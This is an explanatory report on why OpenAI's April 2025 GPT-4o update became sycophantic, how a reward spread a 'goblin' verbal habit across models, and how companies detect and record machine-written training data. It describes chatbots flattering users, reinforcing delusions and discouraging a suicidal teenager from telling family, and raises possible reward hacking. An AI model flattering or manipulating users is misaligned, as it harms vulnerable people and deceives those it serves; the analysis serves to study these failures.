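OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in the week of the rollback. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The account of 2 May describes the training in more detail. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measured.

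A made-up example can show how changes that are harmless separately could do this. Suppose the original rewards score a candid reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one. The thumbs data reduce that lead by 0.15, and the other two changes reduce it by 0.1 each. The candid reply still leads after any one change, but the flattering reply leads by 0.05 after all three. If the model flatters 20% of the time before reinforcement learning and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the original rewards would reduce flattery to about 1%. Any single change would leave it between 3% and 5%. All three together would raise it to 29%, an increase far larger than the separate increases combined.

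OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. User feedback contributed in both accounts, but they differ on whether it was the main cause.

The role of memory is the least certain. OpenAI had seen stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that they did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that adding a user's profile raised sycophancy in all 14 models they tested, which makes memory a more plausible contributor than OpenAI implied.

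To separate the effects of the thumbs data, the memory changes and the fresher data, including how they interact, OpenAI would have to train eight versions of the update, one for each combination. It has the resources to do this with smaller models.

### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy, which its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged. The tests on fixed prompts covered skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models' mirroring of their users, but had not made this work part of the launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

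Engineers made many versions of the update and ran A/B tests on the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it each day. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had also just added to the training reward.

Choosing HH in this way selected for user approval a second time. Even if OpenAI had removed the new reward, so that no version learned from thumbs data, picking the version users liked best would still have favoured a flattering one over a blunter one.

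The strongest warning came from OpenAI's "vibe check", in which experienced staff chat with each new version of the model. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, reported that HH felt off, was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in exaggerated language.

Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI writes that sycophancy did not come up explicitly in its hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal review. In either case, managers chose favourable numbers over the testers' judgement, a decision OpenAI has since called "the wrong call".

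Users in the trial may have liked a model that the public ridiculed days later because an average can hide a small group with strong objections. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so if one in 10,000 disliked the flattery enough to complain publicly, there would be 50,000 complaints. A trial with 100,000 users would include only about ten such people. Public complaints also let users compare examples, while someone in a trial sees only their own conversations and may think the praise is deserved.

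OpenAI promised several changes after the rollback:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results were good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

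OpenAI had also promised in its first explanation to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help with advice users come to regret, but not with flattery they continue to enjoy. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford group on trustworthy AI, told Fortune (2025) that targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but that fully addressing sycophancy would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

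### What the rollback did not fix

GG, the version OpenAI returned to, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. It also changed GG's standing instructions, but later wrote that such instructions affect replies less than further training does.

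OpenAI describes the new thumbs signal as an addition in the April update, so it can't have made GG sycophantic in March. User ratings may still have contributed in another way, because OpenAI said in its first explanation that thumbs feedback is one of the ways it normally teaches its models. Other parts of the training could also have been responsible.

The distinction matters for the harms that people have since attributed to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His conversations about suicide began before HH existed,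 so the four-day update cannot have started them.

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) describes the case as bringing chatbot sycophancy before a jury. Seven more lawsuits followed in November on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was excessively agreeable and psychologically manipulative, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese archive of corporate incidents. The allegation concerns GPT-4o's original release, almost a year before HH.

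More cases followed in 2026. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In one case, a man alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In another, parents allege that ChatGPT helped their daughter stop taking epilepsy medication before her death. No court has tested the claim that stopping the drug contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*).

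Even a verdict against OpenAI would not necessarily show that training on ratings was the cause. A jury could find that the chatbot was unsafe without deciding which reward, stored memory or missing safeguard made it so. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which is another possible factor.

### How OpenAI has measured sycophancy since

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, directly against sycophancy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, the company scored replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use, then used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than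 GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users.

These are large reductions, and they occurred in live use as well as on the test messages. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may not explain the whole improvement. If similar graders supplied both the reward and the measurements, the model could also have hacked the reward by learning to flatter in subtler ways that the graders missed. Independent human judges could check for this by rating replies that the graders had passed.

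Some users found GPT-5 colder and felt as if they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let users choose a friendlier personality. So the company still had a commercial reason to make its model more agreeable, even after it had learned to measure sycophancy.

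OpenAI meanwhile expanded its tests to related harms. After GPT-5's release, it estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update in October 2025 and reported 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations. It also added tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot.

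A model could avoid encouraging emotional dependence and still praise a bad business plan, so tests for emotional reliance can't replace tests for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which covers new default models for ChatGPT, reports on emotional reliance, mental health and factual errors. Its sections on safety, robustness, health and factual accuracy give no separate score for sycophancy, so readers cannot tell from those results whether the improvement in GPT-5 lasted.

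The same document describes a decision somewhat like the one in April 2025. In simulated conversations about self-harm, one of the new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, did significantly worse than its predecessor. Live trials showed no increase in undesirable replies, and OpenAI released the model while promising to investigate the discrepancy. This time the live trials measured whether replies were harmful, which is much better evidence of safety than whether users liked them. But live trials are poor at detecting rare harms. If a seriously bad reply occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a million conversations would contain about ten, and a rise to 13 could easily be due to chance.

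### How OpenAI has used feedback since

OpenAI kept learning from users. GPT-5 included a router, a component that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. This feedback changes which model answers a question, even if the models themselves stay the same.

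OpenAI also tested new models on conversations in which users had reported a factual error. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but the share of responses with at least one error fell by only 3% because GPT-5.5 made more claims in each response. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a check on whether the model repeats the error the user reported. GPT-6 Astra did so significantly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

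This is a safer use of feedback than the one in April 2025. Complaints only determine which conversations OpenAI examines. In the tests for GPT-5.6, at least, a grading model with web access then checks those conversations for errors. Users cannot make a false answer count as correct by liking it. But such a test includes only errors that somebody noticed and reported.

It is unclear how much ratings still count in training. The descriptions of training data for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 mention information that users "provide or generate", but they don't distinguish ratings from conversations or give the weight of either.

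### Goblins and gremlins

The remedies OpenAI announced in April 2025 included a choice of default personalities. It later offered one called Nerdy, whose instructions told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), training for this personality gave the company's models a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

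OpenAI first noticed the pattern in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so the company checked for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the check to include "goblin" and "gremlin". Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

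OpenAI and its users saw a larger increase in mentions of goblins with GPT-5.4 in early 2026. This time the company compared groups of users and found that Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Those figures imply that Nerdy mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If an internet trend had caused the increase, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

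The Nerdy instructions asked for playfulness, which could partly explain this concentration. To see whether training was also involved, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare replies the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score replies with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

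This is good evidence that replies with creatures in them earned higher rewards, but not that the words themselves were the reason. Those replies may also have been more playful in other ways. The habit could spread under either explanation. A better test would be to score the same reply twice, once with "goblin" and once with an ordinary word such as "bug".

One-third of the mentions came from outside Nerdy, where this reward did not apply. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the rate without the instructions was lower. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred from Nerdy responses to the others. The parallel rise fits that explanation, but another reward used in the same training run could have raised both rates. Training the model again without the Nerdy reward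 would have distinguished the two explanations.

### How reused outputs kept the habit going

OpenAI describes the spread as a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive verbal habit, such as mentioning goblins.
3. The habit becomes more common in the replies that the model writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of those replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
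5. The model learns from these examples to produce the habit even more readily.

The first three steps can happen within one round of reinforcement learning. The last two can carry the goblin habit into a later model, which learns to imitate it as part of a good answer. If that model is later trained with reinforcement learning, the KL penalty will tend to preserve the habit.

The process resembles the mathematical models in which selection spreads a trait that accompanies what people like, except that here a reward signal did the selecting instead of users. The habit of mentioning goblins could spread without anyone at OpenAI wanting it or any single reply looking wrong. The company says that one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming, which helps explain why the habit grew through several releases before anyone found the cause.

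GPT-5.5 provides the best evidence that the habit could outlast the personality. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. GPT-5.5, released in April, never had a Nerdy option, yet it used these words more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal habits, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

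OpenAI says GPT-5.5 had the habit because its training started before the company found the cause. The model could have learned it from the reused examples, from the faulty reward if that was still part of its training, or from both. OpenAI did not report what share of the fine-tuning data contained creature words, or train a comparison model on data without them. The evidence shows that the reused examples brought the habit into the training data, but not how much of GPT-5.5's behaviour they caused.

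OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 it relied on a standing instruction in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning the listed creatures, or any other animal, unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. The instruction suppresses the words without changing what the model has learned, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users switch it off. If a later model trained on filtered data without the reward stops mentioning goblins, that will support OpenAI's explanation as a whole, but it won't show which of the two changes mattered more.

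### Whether users' ratings played a part

In its explanation of the goblins, OpenAI mentions users who chose the Nerdy personality, noticed the creatures or complained about the model's manner, but it does not mention users' ratings. The company blames a reward designed to encourage a style, without explaining how it built that reward or whether any human judgements went into it.

Ratings could still have contributed. OpenAI notes in general terms that a habit can spread when a company reuses model outputs as preference data, and its description of GPT-5.5's training data includes material from users. If people gave more thumbs-up to playful replies, and OpenAI trained on those ratings, the ratings would have pushed the model in the same direction as the Nerdy reward. This is speculation, since nothing OpenAI has published about the goblins points to it. The case is evidence that reusing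 a model's outputs can make its behaviour drift, but it would be a mistake to count it as a second example of users' ratings going wrong.

OpenAI's evidence is also stronger for the goblins than for the April update. For the goblins, it compared replies to the same task, followed the words through training and searched the data given to the next model. For the April update, it listed the changes it made and judged which were probably responsible. The interviews in The New York Times confirm from other sources how OpenAI decided to release HH, but the people who blamed user feedback were still OpenAI employees.

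Part of the difference is that mentions of goblins are easy to count. A search for one word can reveal a rise of 175%, and a filter can find the affected examples. No list of words would identify replies in which a model gives in slightly too soon or praises a plan slightly too much, so a similar loop could make a model more sycophantic without anyone noticing. Word filters also miss other habits that came from the same reward, and they can discard legitimate mentions of frogs. A company that records which model wrote each training example, and which reward favoured it, can instead remove all examples from a faulty source, whatever words they contain.

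## Telling human from machine contributions in mixed data

A single label on a piece of training data can't always show what came from a person and what came from a machine. Suppose a delivery will be late, and a user decides to offer the client free shipping on the next order. A chatbot writes the paragraph and adds a promise to send a tracking link. The user corrects the date and explains that a storm closed the port, and then a grammar tool rewords the whole paragraph. The offer, the corrected date and the storm came from the user, while the tracking link and most of the words came from machines, so neither "human" nor "machine" describes the whole paragraph. "Mixed" is accurate, but it would also describe a machine-written essay in which someone fixed a comma.

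It helps to ask separately where the ideas came from and where the wording came from. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D2C-Routing*, use a classification of this kind, which they take from a 2025 benchmark called HART:

| | Human wording | Machine wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Human ideas** | A person writes unaided | A person decides what to say and a model writes or polishes it |
| **Machine ideas** | A person writes up a model's plan | A model writes from a bare topic |

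The delivery paragraph counts mainly as human ideas in machine wording, although the chatbot suggested the tracking link. Labelling each claim separately would deal with the link, but not with claims that the user and the chatbot shaped together. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *IDEALENS* that it is unclear how finely to divide the credit when people and models keep revising each other's ideas.

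### Grading how much a machine did

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, trained a classifier to recognise four degrees of machine involvement: none, light sentence-by-sentence editing, heavier rewriting that keeps the facts, and full generation from a short opening. They started with 600 BBC news articles, 204 introductions to computer science papers and 599 five-sentence stories, and had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 write the machine versions. When GPT-4o wrote them, the classifier identified the correct degree for 98% of the news texts but only 73% of the paper introductions.

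The researchers then used DIPPER, a program that rewords text while keeping its meaning, on the texts that a model had edited or written. Accuracy on news fell to 77% when the test included these rewordings, and to 67% when it also included texts that DIPPER had reworded twice. Both figures include the texts that were not reworded, which the classifier still classified well. If the first test contained one rewording of each text that a model had edited or written, the classifier got only about half of the rewordings right.

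Training on reworded texts raised the two figures to 95% and 93%. It also improved accuracy on texts reworded by GPT-5.1, whose rewordings were not in the training data, but only to 87%. A company can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy if it knows roughly what kind of rewording to expect.

In this study, a text kept its original grade after it was reworded, so a lightly edited BBC article still counted as lightly edited after DIPPER had replaced much of its wording. This grading suits a company that wants to know who supplied the facts, but not one trying to keep machine phrasing out of its training data. Each machine version came from a single prompt, so none of the texts went back and forth between a person and a model as the delivery paragraph did.

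### Machine ideas in human wording

Rajendhran and colleagues built their detector, IdeaLens, to classify documents by their ideas alone. A language model first reduces each document to an outline of what the author decided to say. IdeaLens learns to predict from the outline whether the ideas came from a person or a machine. Its million training labels came from Pangram, a commercial detector that classifies text by its wording. The researchers assumed that ideas and wording usually have the same source, and they paraphrased the outlines so that IdeaLens could not rely on the original phrasing.

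In one test, language models wrote documents from human plans that ranged from a bare topic to a full outline. IdeaLens flagged 95% of the documents written from only a topic as machine-made, but only 7% of those written from a full outline. Pangram still flagged 92% of the documents written from a full outline, which is expected because it detects machine wording and a model had worded them.

To test the reverse case, 17 computer science students and faculty members wrote 50 stories from outlines of machine-written stories, without seeing the originals. IdeaLens flagged 68% of their stories and Pangram 8%. With so few stories, the true rate for IdeaLens could be between 54% and 79%. Some of the stories IdeaLens did not flag may not be errors, because their writers had generally added events or details of their own.

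IdeaLens also performs worse on newer models. It detected 97% of stories from older models but only 51–79% of those from four newer ones. When the researchers extracted the outline five times for documents near the decision threshold, the classification stayed the same for only about half of them. IdeaLens also performs worse on documents under 500 words, so it would be unreliable for a single paragraph in an email.

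Chen and colleagues also found it hard to detect machine ideas in human wording. At a threshold allowing 1% false alarms, their detector found 88% of texts with human ideas in machine wording, but only 74% of those with machine ideas in human wording. For texts of the second kind, it usually recognised the machine ideas, but recognised the wording as human only 64% of the time. The labels may partly explain this. Rajendhran and colleagues point out that earlier datasets, including HART, approximate such texts with machine text that people or programs have altered, so much of the machine's wording remains. On a different dataset, Chen and colleagues' detector scored about as well as random guessing among four equally common classes.

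### Tracing single insights in peer reviews

A single label for a whole document cannot show that a reviewer thought of two criticisms and a chatbot added a third. In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) therefore classify the insight in each sentence of a peer review as human, machine or a combination. They collected 12,660 reviews of 4,057 scientific papers, nearly all from before 2022, when reviewers probably had no help from a language model. Three models then polished these reviews, expanded a few of their criticisms into full reviews, or wrote new reviews from the papers alone.

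The researchers' classifier scored 92–94 out of 100 on the original sentences. When they had GPT-4o rewrite the machine-written sentences as short, plain statements, the score fell to 66–68. Much of the earlier success had come from style, which shows who wrote a sentence but not who had the idea.

Even the lower score may overstate the classifier's performance. The researchers did not rewrite the human-written reviews, so a difference in style remained. GPT-4o also assigned the labels for the polished and expanded reviews, so the classifier partly learned to reproduce GPT-4o's labelling.

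The classifier also relied heavily on neighbouring sentences. It scored about 0.92 out of 1 with the real neighbours. When the researchers replaced these with sentences from unrelated reviews, the score was 0.93 if the replacements had the same origin as the target sentence, but 0.32 if they had a different one. Where the real sentences before and after the target differed in origin, the score was 0.53. The method therefore works better within long stretches by one contributor than at points where the contributor changes.

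Some of the evidence of who wrote a passage comes from its ideas. GPT-4o classified 28% of human insights as drawing on knowledge from outside the paper, such as earlier research, compared with 3% of machine insights. In the delivery paragraph, the storm is the detail most likely to reveal a human contributor, because the chatbot had no information about it. Such details also make human contributions risky to imitate, because a model can learn to invent them, as it did with the medical notes.

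### What the error rates mean for a large dataset

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that by late 2024 language models had written or altered about 18% of the text in consumer complaints about financial products, up to 24% in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases. A company with ten million documents, two million of them machine-written, might want to keep only the human ones.

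In Rajendhran and colleagues' tests, Pangram detected 97.3% of fully machine-made documents and wrongly flagged 0.3% of human ones. IdeaLens detected 91.1% and wrongly flagged 0.6%. The table applies these rates to the ten million documents, and for machine ideas in human wording it uses the results from the 50 stories.

| The two million machine documents | Detector | Machine documents left | Share of the cleaned dataset |
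|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ideas and wording | Pangram | 54,000 | 0.7% |
| Machine ideas and wording | IdeaLens | 178,000 | 2.2% |
| Machine ideas, human wording | Pangram | 1,840,000 | 18.7% |
| Machine ideas, human wording | IdeaLens | 640,000 | 7.4% |

Cleaning works well when a machine produced both the ideas and the wording, but filtering with Pangram leaves the dataset almost unchanged when people have rewritten a machine's ideas. The company could not discover this by running Pangram again, because the remaining documents are the ones Pangram already classified as human. A real dataset would contain both kinds of document, as well as text from newer models that IdeaLens detects less often.

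False alarms matter little here, since IdeaLens would discard only 48,000 of the eight million human documents. They matter more when machine text is rare. If only 1% of the ten million documents came from a machine, IdeaLens would flag about 91,000 machine documents and 59,000 human ones, so 39% of the discarded documents would be human.

Detectors disagree about documents that combine human ideas with machine wording. Across 12 benchmarks of such texts, Pangram classed 56% as machine-made and IdeaLens 5%. A company that used Pangram to filter machine-made text out of its users' documents would discard more than half of those in which a model had only polished the wording of a person's ideas.

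### Human labels that came from a machine

Companies often treat paid annotators' work as human by definition. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk had used a language model for a summarising task. More recent figures vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin recorded what participants copied and pasted during a short survey about drones in the summer of 2025. They suspected 84% of 49 participants on Mechanical Turk of using a language model, but only 8% of 50 on Prolific, a rival site popular with academics.

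These samples are small, and answering a survey differs from labelling data. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean they were working together. The figure for Prolific fell to 2% in a longer version of the survey and to zero when the researchers asked people not to use AI.

Researchers do not always remove machine-written answers when they find them. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed machine-written answers in their data. More than half of the 44 had excluded them and about a quarter had kept them with a label, but six had kept them without any special treatment, so anyone who later trains a model on that data will have no warning that it contains them.

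The researchers' methods of detection were also doubtful. Nearly two-thirds of the 44 treated unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, although that difference could be due to chance.

A choice between two replies leaves even less to go on, because it has no style. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a method for such labels that does not require knowing the right answers. The company first has a language model answer the same questions. It then takes all the questions to which the model gave the same answer, for example those where it preferred reply A, and calculates for each worker:

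score = agreement with other workers on the same question − agreement with them across different questions

Suppose careful workers choose A on 70% of these questions, and any two of them agree on the same question 80% of the time. Their answers to two different questions would match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so a careful worker scores 0.22 (0.80 − 0.58). Someone who copies the language model always answers A, which matches a careful worker's answer 70% of the time whether or not the questions are the same. The copier therefore scores zero, because only agreement that the language model's answers cannot explain raises the score.

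Zhang and colleagues tested this method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot replies, replacing some of the human workers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, which the researchers also used for the comparison answers, while others answered at random or mostly gave the most common answer. A genuine worker outscored a cheat 85% of the time on average, against 65–70% with four other methods. The method is less reliable if the company guesses wrong about which model workers are using, or if workers form their own opinion first and then blend it with the model's answer.

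The method also needs several people to answer the same question. Ordinary user feedback does not provide this, because each user rates replies to their own request. A company could use the method to check its annotators, but not to find out whether a thumbs-up came from a person or from a program acting for one.

### Whether people remember or admit what a machine wrote

People often misremember whether an idea or sentence was their own or an AI's, so asking them can give wrong answers, even though it seems simpler than using a detector. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people each produce 40 short ideas for tackling problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then a sentence about each idea. Participants came up with half of the ideas and wrote half of the sentences themselves, and took the rest from a chatbot. About a week later, they saw the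 sentences again and said where each idea and sentence had come from. The table shows how often they correctly identified the source of the idea.

| | Participant wrote the sentence | Chatbot wrote the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own idea | 92% | 64% |
| Chatbot's idea | 38% | 79% |

People tended to credit an idea to whoever had written the sentence expressing it. They claimed most of the chatbot's ideas as their own after putting them into words, and credited the chatbot with over a third of their own ideas after it had done the writing. They also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. Forty ideas in one session are easy to mix up, so people may better remember a document that mattered to them. But a company may wait much longer than a week to ask them who contributed what.

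The division of work between writer and model can also shift during writing. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) followed 302 people as they wrote an essay with a language model. Participants generally became less confident that they could finish the task alone and trusted the model more. Those who lost confidence asked the model to edit their text directly more often. Those whose confidence held steady contributed more of the final text and felt more like its authors. The results don't show whether the loss of confidence or the reliance on the model came first. Either way, one declaration for the whole essay would not record which parts were written before the writer began handing work to the model.

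Some people who remember using AI will not admit it. Xu and Malkin asked participants whether they had used AI and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. All 150 people on Prolific said no, including the five whose copying and pasting had looked suspicious. On Mechanical Turk, 39% said yes, but some may have been clicking at random. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, which did not forbid AI, nine of the 155 researchers said they had used it for some of their answers. Fear of a penalty may explain part of the difference, but neither survey tested that.

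### When origin matters and when quality is enough

One could argue that a company should judge text by its quality, regardless of who wrote it. The experiments on edits give that view some support. Jeong and colleagues' models learned to write more like clinicians from filtered machine-written summaries, with little loss of accuracy, while training on clinicians' own summaries made them less faithful to the patients' notes. In Misra and colleagues' tests, training on edits made by a language model usually improved new drafts.

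Human writing isn't always good either. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell, but 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Zou and colleagues found no reliable improvement in peer reviews as the human share rose. Human insights pointed to something a reader could check, such as a particular table, more often than AI insights did (31% against 14%), but the language models' judgements of correctness differed too much to show which reviews were better.

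The argument from quality holds where a company can check the text without relying on how convincing it sounds. A program that passes thorough tests is a good training example whoever wrote it, and so is a summary if the source notes support every claim in it. Velutharambath and colleagues are likewise less concerned about machine help in factual tasks and in research explicitly about people working with AI.

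Preference data are meant to record what people want, and even a sensible choice by a language model is not evidence of anyone's preference. Suppose people pick the flattering reply 45% of the time, and a model that some annotators secretly consult picks it 65% of the time. If 30% of the labels come from the model, 51% of the labels in the dataset will favour the flattering reply. Checking each label for plausibility would not reveal the problem, since either choice can be reasonable.

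Reference data also need a known origin. They restrain drift only if they come from outside the loop. A well-written reply from last month's model would pass a quality check but carry that model's habits back into training. OpenAI's goblins spread this way, through replies that seemed harmless one at a time. The company therefore needs to know which model wrote a text, when, and whether a person was involved.

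For each edit pair, the company needs to know who added each fact and whether the model could have known it. The delivery paragraph is a good example of a polite apology, and who wrote it hardly matters for teaching tone. It is useful as evidence of what the user wanted only if the record separates the offer, the date and the storm from the chatbot's tracking link. It is unsuitable as reference data for comparison with machine phrasing.

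Storing the four versions of the paragraph with a note of who made each change would cover all three uses, which no single label does. The company can keep this record when every step happens in its own product. If the user pastes the text into another company's grammar tool and back, the record has a gap, and the company has to rely on a detector or the user's memory.

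## What companies and laws record about the origin of training data

Public records can show that a company trains on its users' data, but they do not separate what the users wrote from what a model wrote. For example, since 24 April 2026, GitHub's terms have allowed it to train AI models on the suggestions from its coding assistant, Copilot, that people with individual plans accept or modify, unless they opt out.

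In its announcement, GitHub lists "outputs accepted or modified by you" as a single kind of data it collects, alongside prompts, the code around the cursor, comments, file names and thumbs ratings. An accepted suggestion is entirely the model's work, while a modified one is partly the user's. GitHub does not say in the announcement whether it keeps the original suggestion with the modified version. Without both, nobody could later work out who wrote which line.

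GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* distinguishes inputs, such as prompts and code context, from outputs, such as suggestions. Inputs can include machine-written text, because once a programmer accepts a suggested line, it becomes part of the code around the cursor, which Copilot receives as input for the next suggestion.

GitHub's policy excludes business and enterprise accounts, and code in enterprise-owned repositories. GitHub also does not train on code that is only stored in private repositories, which it calls code "at rest". But if someone uses Copilot on private code, the snippets it processes can enter the training data. Opting out stops only future collection, and *GitHub Copilot interaction data* reports that GitHub may keep what it has already collected for up to five years.

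GitHub mainly argues that data from real use will help its models understand how developers work and suggest more accurate and secure code. It had already trained on data from employees of its parent company, Microsoft, and reports "increased acceptance rates in multiple languages", but gives no figures. Acceptance rates can also rise because a model makes fewer suggestions, as happened with Cursor's autocomplete, and they don't measure security.

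### The terms of four chatbot companies

GitHub describes its approach as established industry practice, which is accurate for chatbots. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined 28 documents from six American developers and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Anthropic was the last to change; it moved from opt-in to opt-out in September 2025, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*.

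The table compares four of the companies. The entries for OpenAI and Meta come from King and colleagues and describe the policies of May 2025. The entries for Google come from its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and its Google Workspace terms.

| Company | Default for chats | Ratings and other feedback | How long it keeps chats | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on them unless the user opts out | Policies do not specify | Some indefinitely | No training unless the organisation opts in |
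| Anthropic | Trains on them unless the user opts out | May use feedback even after an opt-out | Five years, or 30 days after an opt-out | Exempt |
| Google | Trains on them while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Uses feedback even when the setting is off | 18 months by default, or up to three years if a person has reviewed the chat | No training outside the customer's organisation without permission |
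| Meta | May train on them, with no clear way to opt out | Policies do not specify | As long as Meta needs them | King and colleagues report no specific rule |

Anthropic's exemption covers its work, government and education products, as well as customers who use its models through their own software, according to Dataconomy's *Claude users must opt out of data training before Sept 28 deadline* (2025).

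People who refuse to let a company train on their chats may still contribute training data by rating a reply. If a Gemini user has turned off Keep Activity but submits feedback, Google collects the feedback and up to 24 hours of chats, including any uploaded files. Anthropic's list of training sources, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, has the words "unless users opt out" after chats but not after feedback.

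The entries for OpenAI and Meta are missing, although both companies have trained on ratings. OpenAI described its thumbs-up reward in May 2025, the same month King and colleagues collected the policies, and Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot on users' heart reactions. A policy that does not mention ratings is therefore not evidence that the company doesn't train on them.

The exemption for business customers also affects the data that models learn from. Lawyers and hospital staff who use an assistant through their employer have strong professional reasons to correct its drafts, and most of those corrections stay out of general training. The remaining data probably contain a larger share of personal conversations, where users are less likely to discover that a flattering answer was wrong. None of these companies publishes the figures needed to check this.

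### Where an edited text belongs in the European template

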